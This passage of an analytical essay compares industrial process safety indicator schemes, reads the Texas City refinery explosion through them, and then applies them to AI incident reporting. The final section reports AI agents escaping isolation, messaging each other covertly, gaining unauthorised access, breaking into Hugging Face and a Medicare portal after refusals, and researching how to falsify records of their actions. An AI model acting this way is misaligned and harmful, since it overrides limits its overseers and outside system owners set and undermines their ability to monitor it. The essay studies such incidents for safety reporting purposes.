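| 21 or more alarm failures in five years | 8% | 97% |

The one-year alarm rule is more likely than the Tier 1 rule to detect a doubling, and it needs only one year of records. But a director who applied it every year would have about a 33 per cent chance of at least one false warning in five years. The five-year alarm rule is a fairer comparison because it covers the same period as the Tier 1 rule and has about the same chance of a false warning. It would detect a doubling 97 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the Tier 1 rule, because the site expects three failed alarms a year but only 0.2 Tier 1 events.

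One year of tests is still a small sample. Three failures in 40 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 20 per cent for the true failure rate. The calculation also assumes that alarms fail independently. If the site bought 15 of them in one faulty batch, that fault could cause six failures, and the one-year rule would give false warnings more than 8 per cent of the time.

The alarm rules can also only detect that alarms are getting worse, which matters when someone overfills a tank. But both leaks came from a fault in the rubber of the seals, which no alarm test would find.

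Suppose that in the following year nothing leaks, six alarms fail and technicians finish only half the repairs on time. The Tier 1 rate drops from 0.5 to zero. Anyone who saw only Tiers 1 and 2 would think the site had improved, while its overfill protection was deteriorating.

### What four readers would learn

The site manager can obtain every record under any of the schemes, but each scheme draws his attention to a different item. HSG254 puts two figures outside tolerance beside three failed alarms, so he would probably look at alarm maintenance first. The OECD report shows two leaks with one cause, which points towards purchasing. RP 754 gives most prominence to the hexane in the bund.

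He would still need the records behind the percentages. Three alarms failed and three repairs were late, but the figure is 70 per cent whether or not the late repairs were to the failed alarms. If technicians fixed all three alarms within a day and let three minor faults wait, the delay hardly matters. If the late repairs were to the alarms, three tanks spent weeks without overfill alarms.

He should also check where the failures were. The two tank farms at HSE's site used to be separate businesses, so they may have different equipment and habits. If each has 20 alarms and all three failures were at one farm, its failure rate is 15 per cent and the other's is zero. He would then know where to look, though this would not prove that the farms differ, because chance alone would put all three failures at the same farm 23 per cent of the time.

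The board would react differently to each report. Under HSG254's traffic-light system, the control for instruments and alarms could be rated red because the repair figure is so far outside tolerance. Under RP 754, the directors would see a Tier 1 rate nearly nine times that of US refineries and might spend money on preventing a repeat of one unlucky leak. According to a briefing note on the website of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, only a few indicators usually reach the board, typically those on major accidents, near misses or regulatory compliance. Where that happens, the directors would learn of the hexane release under any scheme, but the late repairs might be reported no higher than the site manager.

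A regulator's inspector who asks for the HSG254 report can see that alarm repairs are late and ask which tanks are affected. She cannot judge whether three failures in 40 is a poor result by comparing it with the site next door, because that site may test different alarms or define failure differently. The OECD report has the same drawback, and it may omit alarms if the site has picked other topics. RP 754 gives her Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures with common definitions, but differences between small sites on these figures would mostly reflect luck.

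Neither HSG254 nor the OECD's guidance for industry requires the site to send its neighbours anything. RP 754 does, but the neighbours would learn only that there was one Tier 1 event and no Tier 2 events. They would not know that the bund caught the liquid, so they might think the release was more dangerous than it was. Nor would they know that three tanks had lost an overfill alarm. A site that wanted to be fair to them would also explain where the hexane went and publish the alarm figures.

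### What each design shows and hides

| | HSG254 | OECD guidance | RP 754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison between sites | Hidden, because each site writes its own indicators | Hidden, for the same reason | Visible in Tiers 1 and 2, but only across many sites or years |
| Condition of a single control | Visible for every control that has a pair of indicators | Visible if the site picks the topic and measures results | Visible only inside the site, if it chooses that control for Tier 3 or 4 |
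| Controls nobody chose to measure | Hidden, though the list of controls makes gaps easier to spot | Hidden, though the list of topics may prompt someone to ask | Hidden until a release reaches Tier 1 or 2 |
| Failures common to several controls | Partly visible when several controls get worse together | Partly visible if the site picks topics such as staffing | Hidden in the published counts |
| Under-reporting | Weakens most lagging indicators | Weakens most counts of incidents | Weakens Tier 3 much more than Tier 1 |
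| Pressure to reclassify events | From one control to another | Low, because the site can change the indicator itself | Strong near the thresholds, because the counts are public |

The main strength of RP 754 is its common definitions, which make it possible to compare sites. They came out of a CCPS effort, begun in 2006, to find measures that companies across the chemical and petroleum industries could use to compare themselves. But at the average refinery rate, the storage site would take about 87 years to record ten Tier 1 events, and even ten is a small number for a comparison. A company with 50 such sites would record ten in under two years.

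HSG254 is best for a single control because it requires the site to measure the result and check the work for each critical control. The OECD report contains the same alarm figures only because the site picked maintenance and chose measures of results. If the site had relied on the activities indicator, it would have reported "yes" this year and probably every year.

The bund did more than anything else to limit the harm from the hexane, but no indicator in HSG254's example names it. HSE lists the loss of liquid into and outside the bund among the site's main scenarios, yet its final indicators cover only hoses, pumps, valves, flanges, pipes, tanks and instruments. A cracked bund wall or a bund drain left open could go unnoticed unless the company treats the bund as safety-critical equipment. In the three reports, only RP 754's zero severity score shows that the bund worked. RP 754 also counts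 a large release whatever its cause, so it can reveal a weakness that nobody had thought of, but only after the hexane has escaped.

Seals made of the wrong rubber leaked at opposite ends of the site. Under HSG254, both leaks count under inspection and maintenance, but they could also count under plant change, because HSE includes the choice of correct materials in that control. If the site counts them under both, a manager may more easily see that the maintenance team was not solely at fault. A shortage of technicians would be harder to spot as a common cause, because late repairs in every control would look like separate small delays.

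Under RP 754, API collects more information on causes than it publishes. For each Tier 1 and Tier 2 event, it asks for one to three causes from a long list, and its list of leak points distinguishes a failed gasket from the wrong gasket or loose bolts. A site would learn little from its single entry, but with hundreds of entries API could find that the same fault was causing leaks at many sites. The other two schemes can't do this because they don't pool records. The hose leak would be missing from API's data because the form doesn't cover Tier 3.

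The hose leak is more likely to go unreported than the loss of 1,400 kg of hexane into a bund, which a site can hardly overlook. The 60 kg from the hose may evaporate before a supervisor arrives, and the only witness may be a customer's driver in a hurry to leave. If he says nothing, HSG254's count of leaks falls from two to one, the OECD report no longer shows a repeated cause and the Tier 3 count falls to zero. The published Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures stay the same. Alarm tests depend less on people volunteering bad news, though a technician could still sign for a test he had not done.

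**Pressure to reclassify.** A site under pressure to keep its Tier 1 count at zero could dispute the classification of the hexane leak in several ways. If the leak lasted 90 minutes at a steady rate instead of an hour, 933 kg escaped in any one hour, which makes it a Tier 2 event. If the site estimates the loss from the fall in the tank's level, a one-centimetre gauge error could change the tier, because in a tank 10 metres across, 1,400 kg of hexane lowers the level by about 27 millimetres and 1,000 kg by about 19.

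Under API, a company can choose before any release occurs whether to classify a material from laboratory analysis or from its safety data sheet, provided that it uses the same method consistently. For a liquid close to the boundary between two hazard categories, this choice can raise the Tier 1 threshold from 1,000 to 2,000 kg.

People can be hard to classify too. At HSE's storage site, the customers' contract drivers fill their own vehicles. Suppose the leaking hose had burned a driver who needed medical treatment but not hospital admission. That would be a Tier 2 event if he counts as a contractor, but not if he counts as a third party, because Tier 2 has no injury test for third parties. API's examples of third parties include delivery drivers who are not under contract, so the status of drivers whose contracts are with the customers is open to argument.

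HSG254 has no thresholds for managers to argue over, but they may still disagree about which control failed. For example, the head of maintenance would prefer both leaks to count under plant change. Counting leaks under the wrong control does less damage than moving an event out of Tier 1, because the leaks stay in the report and someone still has to act on them.

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that people are always tempted to make their figures look better, and it advises caution about tying bonuses to process safety measures. It also suggests treating a poor result on a leading indicator as good news, because the company can fix the problem before an incident. Managers would accept that more easily for three failed alarms reported only within the site than for a Tier 1 event reported to the neighbours.

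### Where published reviews disagree

Bellamy and Sol (2012), in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, examined guidance from HSE, the OECD, API and others for the Dutch government, which wanted indicators its inspectors could use. They give 30 criteria for a good set of indicators, ten of them for regulators. Their review supports the arithmetic above. They argue that major accidents are so improbable that anyone who wants to follow safety over time must use more frequent events. On that criterion, the alarm tests are a good measure for the storage site and the Tier 1 count is a poor one.

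Bellamy and Sol also suggest that standardising figures, for example by hours worked, could help regulators to compare companies. This would adjust for size but not for small numbers, and the storage site's rate would still jump between 0 and 0.5. They also want an indicator that nobody can manipulate, which none of the three schemes provides. They are right that a figure which is always on target should prompt a search for a better one, and the OECD report's annual "yes" would be the first to replace.

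Opinions differ on who should define the indicators. Bellamy and Sol say that a company needs indicators made for its own site, while a regulator needs general and unambiguous ones. The briefing note says that indicators used under the Seveso III Directive, the EU's law on major chemical hazards, belong to the operator, and that outside bodies such as government agencies generally should not define them, though a site might agree on a set to share with inspectors. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports that authorities have worked with industry on indicators for ageing equipment and for offshore oil, so outside definitions can work for a particular shared risk. An inspectorate could do the same for high-level alarms by asking every storage site how many it tested and how many failed, and each site could keep its own indicators for everything else.

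That proposal conflicts with API's view that only Tiers 1 and 2 suit comparison between companies. The IChemE Safety Centre disagrees with API and has published leading measures, including one for barriers that fail on test, partly so that companies can compare results. But it lets each company decide which barriers are safety-critical. If one site included only its overfill alarms and another included every gauge, their failure rates would not be comparable. A narrow definition, such as high-level alarms on tanks of flammable liquid, would avoid most of this problem.

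The reviewers also disagree about how to describe HSG254. The IChemE Safety Centre groups it with RP 754 among guides that focus more on lagging indicators, though it accepts that both also explain how to set leading ones. HSE says its aim is to switch the emphasis towards leading indicators, and its final set for the storage site has more leading than lagging indicators. The Centre's description fits RP 754's public tiers much better than HSG254.

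Part of the disagreement comes from the labels. A failed alarm test is lagging under HSG254 and an outcome under the OECD guidance, but the IChemE Safety Centre counts it among its leading measures. In RP 754 it belongs to Tier 4, towards the end of the scale that the CSB's Manuel Gomez called "leading", according to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*. *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016) found that guidance and other secondary literature divide indicators into leading and lagging, while primary research questions the division. The storage site gives some support to the primary research, because its manager has to repair the same three alarms whatever the label.

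ISHN reported that the CSB found RP 754 useful overall and noted that it counts contractors' incidents and hours, which earlier indicators had generally left out. That is an improvement at a site where contractors do much of the work. RP 754 may still miss the drivers who handle the hoses at the storage site's gantries, because customers hire them.

A more basic objection to all three schemes is that, according to Bellamy and Sol, research has not yet found significant quantitative links between the methods, the measures and major accidents. *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?* is harsher, describing many indicators used in industry as numbers whose relation to how accidents happen is questionable at least.

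The objection is stronger for some figures in the table than for others. An alarm that fails to sound removes one of the defences against overfilling a tank, so alarm failures clearly matter, but it would take a statistical study to show how much the risk of fire rises when failures go from three to six. For the "yes" to whether a testing system exists, even the direction of the link to fire risk is doubtful, because technicians may not follow the system.

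## Texas City before the 2005 explosion, read through each scheme

The storage site's records were invented, so they cannot show whether a scheme would have picked up the signs of a real disaster. BP's Texas City refinery kept records for years before the 2005 explosion, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) collects many of them.

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower, and technicians had not calibrated it for the liquid inside. At 1.04 pm it showed 2.4 metres and falling when the true level was 48 metres, and a separate high-level alarm had failed. Ten minutes later the liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and three relief valves opened and sent about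 196,500 litres to a blowdown drum. The drum, a vessel that collects such discharges, had a stack that was open to the air and had no flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around office trailers, the nearest of them 37 metres from the drum, and injured another 180 people.

### What the records contained

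In July 2004, the site told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that its recordable injury rate was the best ever. BP's formula for the rate counted each death the same as an injury. Three people died at the site that year. At a refinery with 1,800 employees, three deaths would raise the rate by 0.17 per 100 workers, as much as three cuts that needed stitches.

Leaks, or losses of containment, rose by contrast from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, an increase of 52 per cent. Chance cannot plausibly explain a rise this large in numbers of this size, though fuller reporting might explain some of it.

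The refinery's computers also held data on 19 starts of the tower, from April 2000 to the day of the accident. In 14 of the 18 earlier starts, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, so operators could not tell how much was in the tower. They often overfilled it on purpose, because too low a level could damage the furnace. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start. In two starts after the beginning of 2003, the pressure passed the point at which the relief valves open, which probably sent vapour to the drum, but nobody investigated either start.

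The CSB found eight serious incidents involving the blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004. Six put flammable vapour at or near ground level, and two involved fires. In February 1994, operators misled by a faulty gauge overfilled another tower in the same unit, and its relief valves opened. The CSB's summary says that neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated the eight releases, though a later chapter says that three were investigated.

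The tower's sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for several years. The CSB found no record of any work on the level gauge in the five years before the accident. Operators reported both faults during the shutdown, but supervisors put off repairing the gauge until after the restart because the schedule was too tight.

Much other maintenance was late too. A study in 2002 found many inspections overdue. In a 2003 assessment, the part of the refinery that included the tower scored below the minimum on 22 of 24 elements of maintenance and reliability. The share of process safety actions closed on target fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004, against a goal of 90. By the end of 2004, the site had closed only a third of the actions from process safety investigations.

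The table classifies these records under the three schemes, along with two accidents from 2004 and the cuts to the training department, whose staff fell from 28 in 1998 to eight in 2004.

| Record | HSG254 control and indicator | OECD topic | RP 754 tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate, "best ever" in July 2004 | None | Accident reporting, which suggests a similar rate | None, unless a release caused the injury |
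| 399 losses of containment in 2002, 607 in 2004 | Inspection and maintenance, lagging, where equipment failed | Accident reporting | 1, 2 or 3, by size and effect |
| Pipe fire in March 2004, $30 million of damage | Inspection and maintenance, lagging | Maintenance | 1 |
| Escape of hot water and steam in September 2004, two deaths | Plant design, lagging | Design; procedures and work permits | 1 |
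| Tower level above its gauge in 14 of 18 starts, 2000 to 2005 | Operating procedures, lagging | Procedures and work permits | 3, if the site has set a limit |
| Eight incidents at the blowdown drum, 1994 to 2004 | Plant design, lagging | Investigation; follow-up | 1 or 2 if large enough, otherwise 3 |
| Faulty gauge, sight glass and alarms | Instruments and alarms, lagging | Maintenance | 4 |
| Overdue inspections, 2002 | Inspection and maintenance, leading | Maintenance | 4 |
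| Safety actions closed: 95% in 2002, 79% in 2004 | Leading, under the control each action concerns | Follow-up | 4 |
| Training staff cut from 28 to 8 | Staff competence, leading | Staffing and training; management of change | 4, if the site tracks training |

Every record except the injury rate could fit into all three schemes. Whether anyone would have seen it under a given scheme depends on what the refinery chose to measure and who received the figures.

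### Who would have heard, and when

The public would have learned least from RP 754. The pipe fire and the escape of steam were both Tier 1 events, and a discharge of liquid from another unit's blowdown drum in August 2004 may have been a third. A contractor's fatal fall inside a tower that May was not one, because no release caused it. In 2011, the first year of API's figures, refineries averaged 2.2 Tier 1 events each, so two or three would not have made Texas City stand out.

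Severity scores would have been more alarming, because two deaths receive the maximum points for harm to people, but API's national summary omits the scores. The neighbours might also not have received the annual figures for 2004 until after the explosion.

The neighbours would also have missed most of the rise in leaks. In 2011, 75 refineries reported 524 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, an average of about seven each. If Texas City had reported ten times that average in 2004, more than 500 of its 607 losses of containment would still have been in Tier 3. Under RP 754, employees would have received those figures every year if the refinery had chosen small leaks as a Tier 3 indicator. Managers counting leaks each month could have seen the number rise during 2003 and 2004.

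HSG254 could have given the earliest warning about the tower itself. The tower was started up about every three months, and in more than three-quarters of those starts the liquid rose above the gauge's range. A refinery that counted these high-level starts would probably have seen the pattern by the spring of 2001, four years before the explosion. The figure would have gone to the refinery's senior managers. Under HSE's traffic-light option, a red rating for the unit would also have reached the directors in London.

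HSG254 begins with the company's own accident scenarios. BP and Amoco had reviewed the unit's hazards in 1993, 1998 and 2003 without identifying that an overfilled tower could send liquid out through the drum. A separate safety review had dismissed overfilling as not credible because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. A team that relied on these reviews would have had no reason to count high levels in the tower. HSE also tells companies to look at past incidents. That should have led the team to the 1994 overfilling, though the 1998 review had missed it.

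Suppose the refinery had counted starts with high levels as a leading indicator and accidents at the tower as a lagging one. The leading indicator would have been bad every year, while the lagging one stayed at zero. A manager who followed HSE's advice for that pattern could have dropped the leading indicator and dismissed the warning, whereas the OECD's advice would have given him a reason to keep it.

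The OECD's list of topics would have been most useful for the staff cuts, because it treats a reduction in staff as a change that needs a risk review. BP's policy at Texas City also covered staffing changes, but the refinery generally did not review them. In 1999 it merged two control-room posts into one. A review of a further expansion in 2001 recommended two control-room operators at every planned start-up, but managers did not apply this to the tower. On the day of the accident, one operator was running three units and a start-up. BP had estimated that the three units took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even in normal operation.

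The OECD suggests measuring how closely changes follow the company's procedures. At Texas City, this measure could have shown missed reviews from 1999 onwards, although the OECD first published its guidance in 2003. The results would have gone to the managers responsible for the change process, and possibly no higher.

### Warnings that could have escaped all three

Some records would have been missing or misleading even if the refinery had adopted a scheme in good faith. BP had a computer programme that recorded when a unit went outside its operating limits, and refinery managers cited it to their superiors as an important way of controlling risk. But the programme had no upper limit for the tower's level, and nobody had switched on the function that reported breaches to managers, so a Tier 3 count drawn from it would have been zero.

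The tower's level instruments were also absent from the refinery's list of critical instruments, so an indicator for the share of safety-critical alarms tested on time could have been 100 per cent without covering them. The CSB found that the blowdown drum's alarm was on the list, though under the wrong name, and that technicians tested it by pushing its float with a rod. This could make the alarm sound even though the float was damaged and would not rise in liquid, so a count of failed tests would not have revealed the defect.

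Signatures were unreliable as well. The day before the accident, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, then initialled the form to show the checks were complete. BP's maintenance software let staff close a job before anyone had done the work. An indicator that counts completed forms or closed jobs would have counted such cases as successes, so even the 95 per cent closure rate in 2002 may overstate the work done.

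Twelve of the 15 victims died in a double-wide trailer that the refinery had put beside the unit without the authorisation its change process required. An indicator of the share of changes that followed the procedures might miss such a trailer if it were calculated only from submitted forms. To find it, someone would have had to walk round the site and compare what was there with the approvals on file.

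### What hindsight adds

The CSB knew which tower had overfilled and could look through five years of its data, whereas a manager in 2004 had to watch 29 refining units and four chemical units without knowing which would explode. Judging whether his indicators would have helped also requires knowing how many other units had equally bad figures and no disaster. The tower itself had been started 18 times without a disaster, and nearly all of those starts broke a limit. The figures show that the refinery was in poor condition, but they could not have shown when an explosion would happen, or that one was certain.

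The comparison is also partly made in hindsight, because HSG254 and RP 754 did not exist before the explosion. API wrote RP 754 in response to this accident, so one would expect the standard to cover the records that mattered here.

Using one of the schemes would also have changed the records themselves. Some workers at Texas City feared retaliation if they reported safety problems. If each leak had counted against the refinery in public, they might have reported fewer than 607. But a scheme that collected near-miss reports and protected the people who made them might have produced a higher and more accurate count.

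### What BP already knew

The BP refinery's process safety group tracked the closure of actions, equipment inspections and relief valve tests, all of which could serve as leading indicators under HSG254 or in Tier 4. But these figures did not count towards the refinery's performance contract or anyone's bonus. In the bonus scheme for 2003 to 2004, cost leadership carried half the weight and safety a tenth, and the only safety measure was the injury rate.

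Executives in London had also seen the 2002 study, which raised serious concerns about a major accident and recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. That October, the head of refining told the refineries that their finances were in "crisis mode", and the manager of the area containing the tower ordered cuts, including a halt to new training courses.

In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told its other managers that Texas City's process safety losses that year came to $136 million, more than 90 per cent of the total for all BP's refining. In November, a presentation to every supervisor on the site included a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work".

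In 2004, three BP specialists, including Texas City's process safety manager, published an article on the lessons of the Grangemouth incidents. They wrote that injury figures such as days away from work do not give a good indication of process safety, and advised companies to develop indicators for major hazards.

Some of this information was lost as it passed up the company. The 2004 report on refining and marketing to BP's chief executive described real advances in safety but left out the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City. Executives who did hear about the accidents mostly approved the wrong remedy, which was the refinery managers' proposal to enforce work rules more strictly. During 2004 the refinery also adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent.

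BP's board commissioned an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine safety at its five US refineries. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) warns that time without an accident does not necessarily mean all is well and can breed complacency. According to the CSB, the panel found that BP's corporate system did not effectively measure process safety at any of the five refineries and that reliance on injury rates had impaired the company's view of its risks. CBS News reported the panel's central conclusion that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety.

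The panel's diagnosis fits the executives who saw little besides the injury rate. It is less apt for those who had seen the 2002 study or heard the process safety manager, because they had the right information but did not use it effectively. A scheme could have given the refinery a figure that nobody had compiled, such as the number of startups with too high a liquid level, but it would have added little to the repeated warnings about worn-out equipment that managers had declined to pay to fix.

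The closure rate shows how much the consequences attached to a figure can matter. BP removed the rate from its bonus formula in 2003, and the process safety manager blamed this for the fall that followed. He may have been right, though budgets were also tight in those years. Restoring the bonus would have let staff earn it by closing actions they had not finished.

### Rules that compel a response

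HSG254 has the most direct rules, because it expects someone to follow up every breach of a tolerance and to investigate every failure that a lagging indicator shows.

Texas City's target of closing 90 per cent of safety actions was close to a tolerance. In September 2004, the process safety manager told the head of the refinery that only 63 per cent of actions had been completed in the second quarter. In March 2005, before the explosion, the operations manager brought up the closure rate with a BP refining executive. Managers had reported the missed target to the people in charge, as HSE would want, but the refinery's response, after six months, was to add the closure rate to its list of goals.

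The weakness of HSE's rule is that it requires a response without saying what counts as one. It sets no deadline and reserves no money, and the managers who receive the figure may be the ones who cut the budget. The OECD guidance makes acting on the results a separate step, which is harder to forget, but leaves the choice of action to the company.

RP 754 puts pressure on a company by having it report its figures to people outside management, including employees. In January 2005, a survey of more than 1,000 employees at Texas City found an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. If the employees had been given the figures for leaks, they could have used them to support their concerns.

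Publishing process safety figures under RP 754 might also have changed where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, focused its attention. OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so the low injury rate that reassured BP's executives also made Texas City a lower priority for inspectors. However, RP 754 does not require anyone to act on the published figures, and the Tier 1 count for 2004 might have looked ordinary.

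None of the three schemes requires a company to stop a unit when an indicator is bad. BP's own procedures came closer, because they set conditions for a restart. A technical team was supposed to verify the alarms and instruments and confirm that nonessential people had left the area, and then the refinery's operations manager and process safety manager had to authorise the start. The review never took place because the coordinator responsible did not know that it applied. The share of starts with a completed review would have been a good leading indicator, if someone outside the unit had counted the starts from the computer records instead of the forms.

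The Baker panel recommended both leading and lagging indicators and, according to CBS News, an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years. None of the three schemes provides for such a monitor, who could tell the directors each year which warnings managers had received and what had happened since.

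## AI incident reports compared with RP 754's event counts

API could base a public count on releases because people usually agree on when hexane has left a tank. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by running code, visiting websites and using other software. For an agent, the nearest counterpart to a loss of primary containment is getting past a limit, set by its developer or by the owner of another computer system, without permission. For example, the developer may have cut the agent off from the internet, or the owner may require a password or refuse a request.

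Under RP 754, a large enough release counts even if it hurts nobody, whereas government rules for AI incidents mostly define them by harm.

### What the current rules count

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and developers may comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm BCLP says a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*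 gives a deadline of 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

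New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. The governor first signed the Act in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026. According to Fisher Phillips, the December version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

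The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* gives countries a common way to describe incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It imposes no duty and leaves the response to each country. According to techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), the OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard.

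| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days from awareness | AI Office and national authorities | Voluntary route to a legal duty that the Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
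| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| OECD framework | Events in which AI leads to harm | None | Each country decides | Non-binding |

The EU varies its deadlines with the kind of harm, but none of the four sorts incidents into tiers that could be counted. The public will also see little, because the EU's reports go to officials and the California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state's emergency office will produce a report on the incidents it receives, starting in 2027.

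### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for help outside the test.

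*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

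Read literally, RP 754 would keep this event out of its public tiers. It injured nobody, API's cost test covers only fires and explosions, and stolen data has no threshold quantity. To apply the standard's logic instead, one must first decide which boundary matters, and OpenAI's account offers several candidates:

- On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents, although OpenAI had not given them a way to communicate.
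- On 26 May, agents reached the internet without permission.
- On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of a piece of OpenAI's internal software.
- On 11 July, agents extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

Containment failed by 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, if the boundary is the test environment. If the boundary is the edge of another company's systems, containment probably failed in July, though that is arguable because agents in an unrelated run had written to Hugging Face through other people's accounts on 26 May.

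The number of events is just as uncertain. API counts each release once, so the attack would be one event. Counting by outside party gives three, since agents also took over an application that a customer ran on the cloud service Modal and used someone's account at an organisation OpenAI does not name. Counting by agent gives about 700. One developer could defensibly report the attack as one event and another as about 700.

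California's law did not cover the event. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law's category for deceptive models comes closest to covering it, because the agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, and it is a matter of judgement whether their behaviour shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

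The event looks more like a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code, which would have given OpenAI five days to report it from 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack. However, the EU's rules cover models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, played a smaller part. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could therefore dispute whether the rules applied.

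### The Medicare portal

The other case began with a question about medical spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, which is a month too late according to those documents.

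OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australia) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of past runs |
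| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency. A 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the date forward to 27 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline to 15 August. Neither could have shortened the first stretch of up to 54 days, because both deadlines run from when the developer finds out. In any case, the laws would not have required a report, since nobody was harmed.

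Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent as having scaled a fence after the portal refused it information. His description suggests a workable boundary, with reading public pages counted as ordinary use and getting round a refusal counted as crossing the line. Marles also called the agent's contacts with three other government bodies entirely normal, but according to documents tabled later, the agent had tried to get non-public data from one of them, the health agency. Under RP 754's logic, a failed attempt of that kind would be a challenge to a safety system and belong in Tier 3.

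### A trial scale for agents

A made-up scale with RP 754's structure shows how hard the severity thresholds are to set.

| Trial tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Changes or controls a system belonging to someone else, or obtains personal data |
| 2 | Reads non-public data on a system belonging to someone else |
| 3 | Gets past a limit inside its developer's own systems, or tries and fails to enter someone else's |

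The Hugging Face attack is clearly Tier 1, and the escapes inside OpenAI in May and June are mostly Tier 3. The Medicare breach is also Tier 1 because creating the test file changed the server. Without that file, it would probably be Tier 2. An event that Marles called relatively minor is therefore in the same tier as the takeover of 41 servers.

Exempting small changes would fix this case but create another problem, because even a small file can give an agent lasting access. API solved the same problem for chemicals by sorting them into hazard categories, and a committee could draw up similar categories for data. Passwords and other credentials would be like the most toxic gases, because a tiny amount does great harm, while internal file names would be like a weak acid.

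It would have to do this before the next incident, because afterwards the developer has reason to call the incident small, and an embarrassed government may be torn over how to describe it. On the same day, Marles called the Medicare breach minor and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it unacceptable.

OpenAI is developing severity-based triggers for its own staff, covering attempts to get past boundaries, unauthorised co-ordination between agents and circumvention of other parties' security. These would resemble the tolerances in HSG254, since the company sets them and acts on them, but they would not let anyone compare OpenAI with another developer.

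### Hours, tasks and tokens

A developer that runs ten times as many agents will probably have more incidents, so a fair comparison has to divide incident counts by some measure of exposure. Refineries use hours worked, which companies already record. None of the obvious equivalents for AI is as stable.

| Denominator | How the rate can change while the agents behave no better or worse |
|---|---|
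| Hours worked by employees | One engineer can launch thousands of agents, so staff hours barely reflect exposure |
| Agent-hours | Faster computers finish the same tasks in half the time, and the rate doubles |
| Tasks | A one-minute lookup counts the same as several days of attempts at an unsolvable problem |
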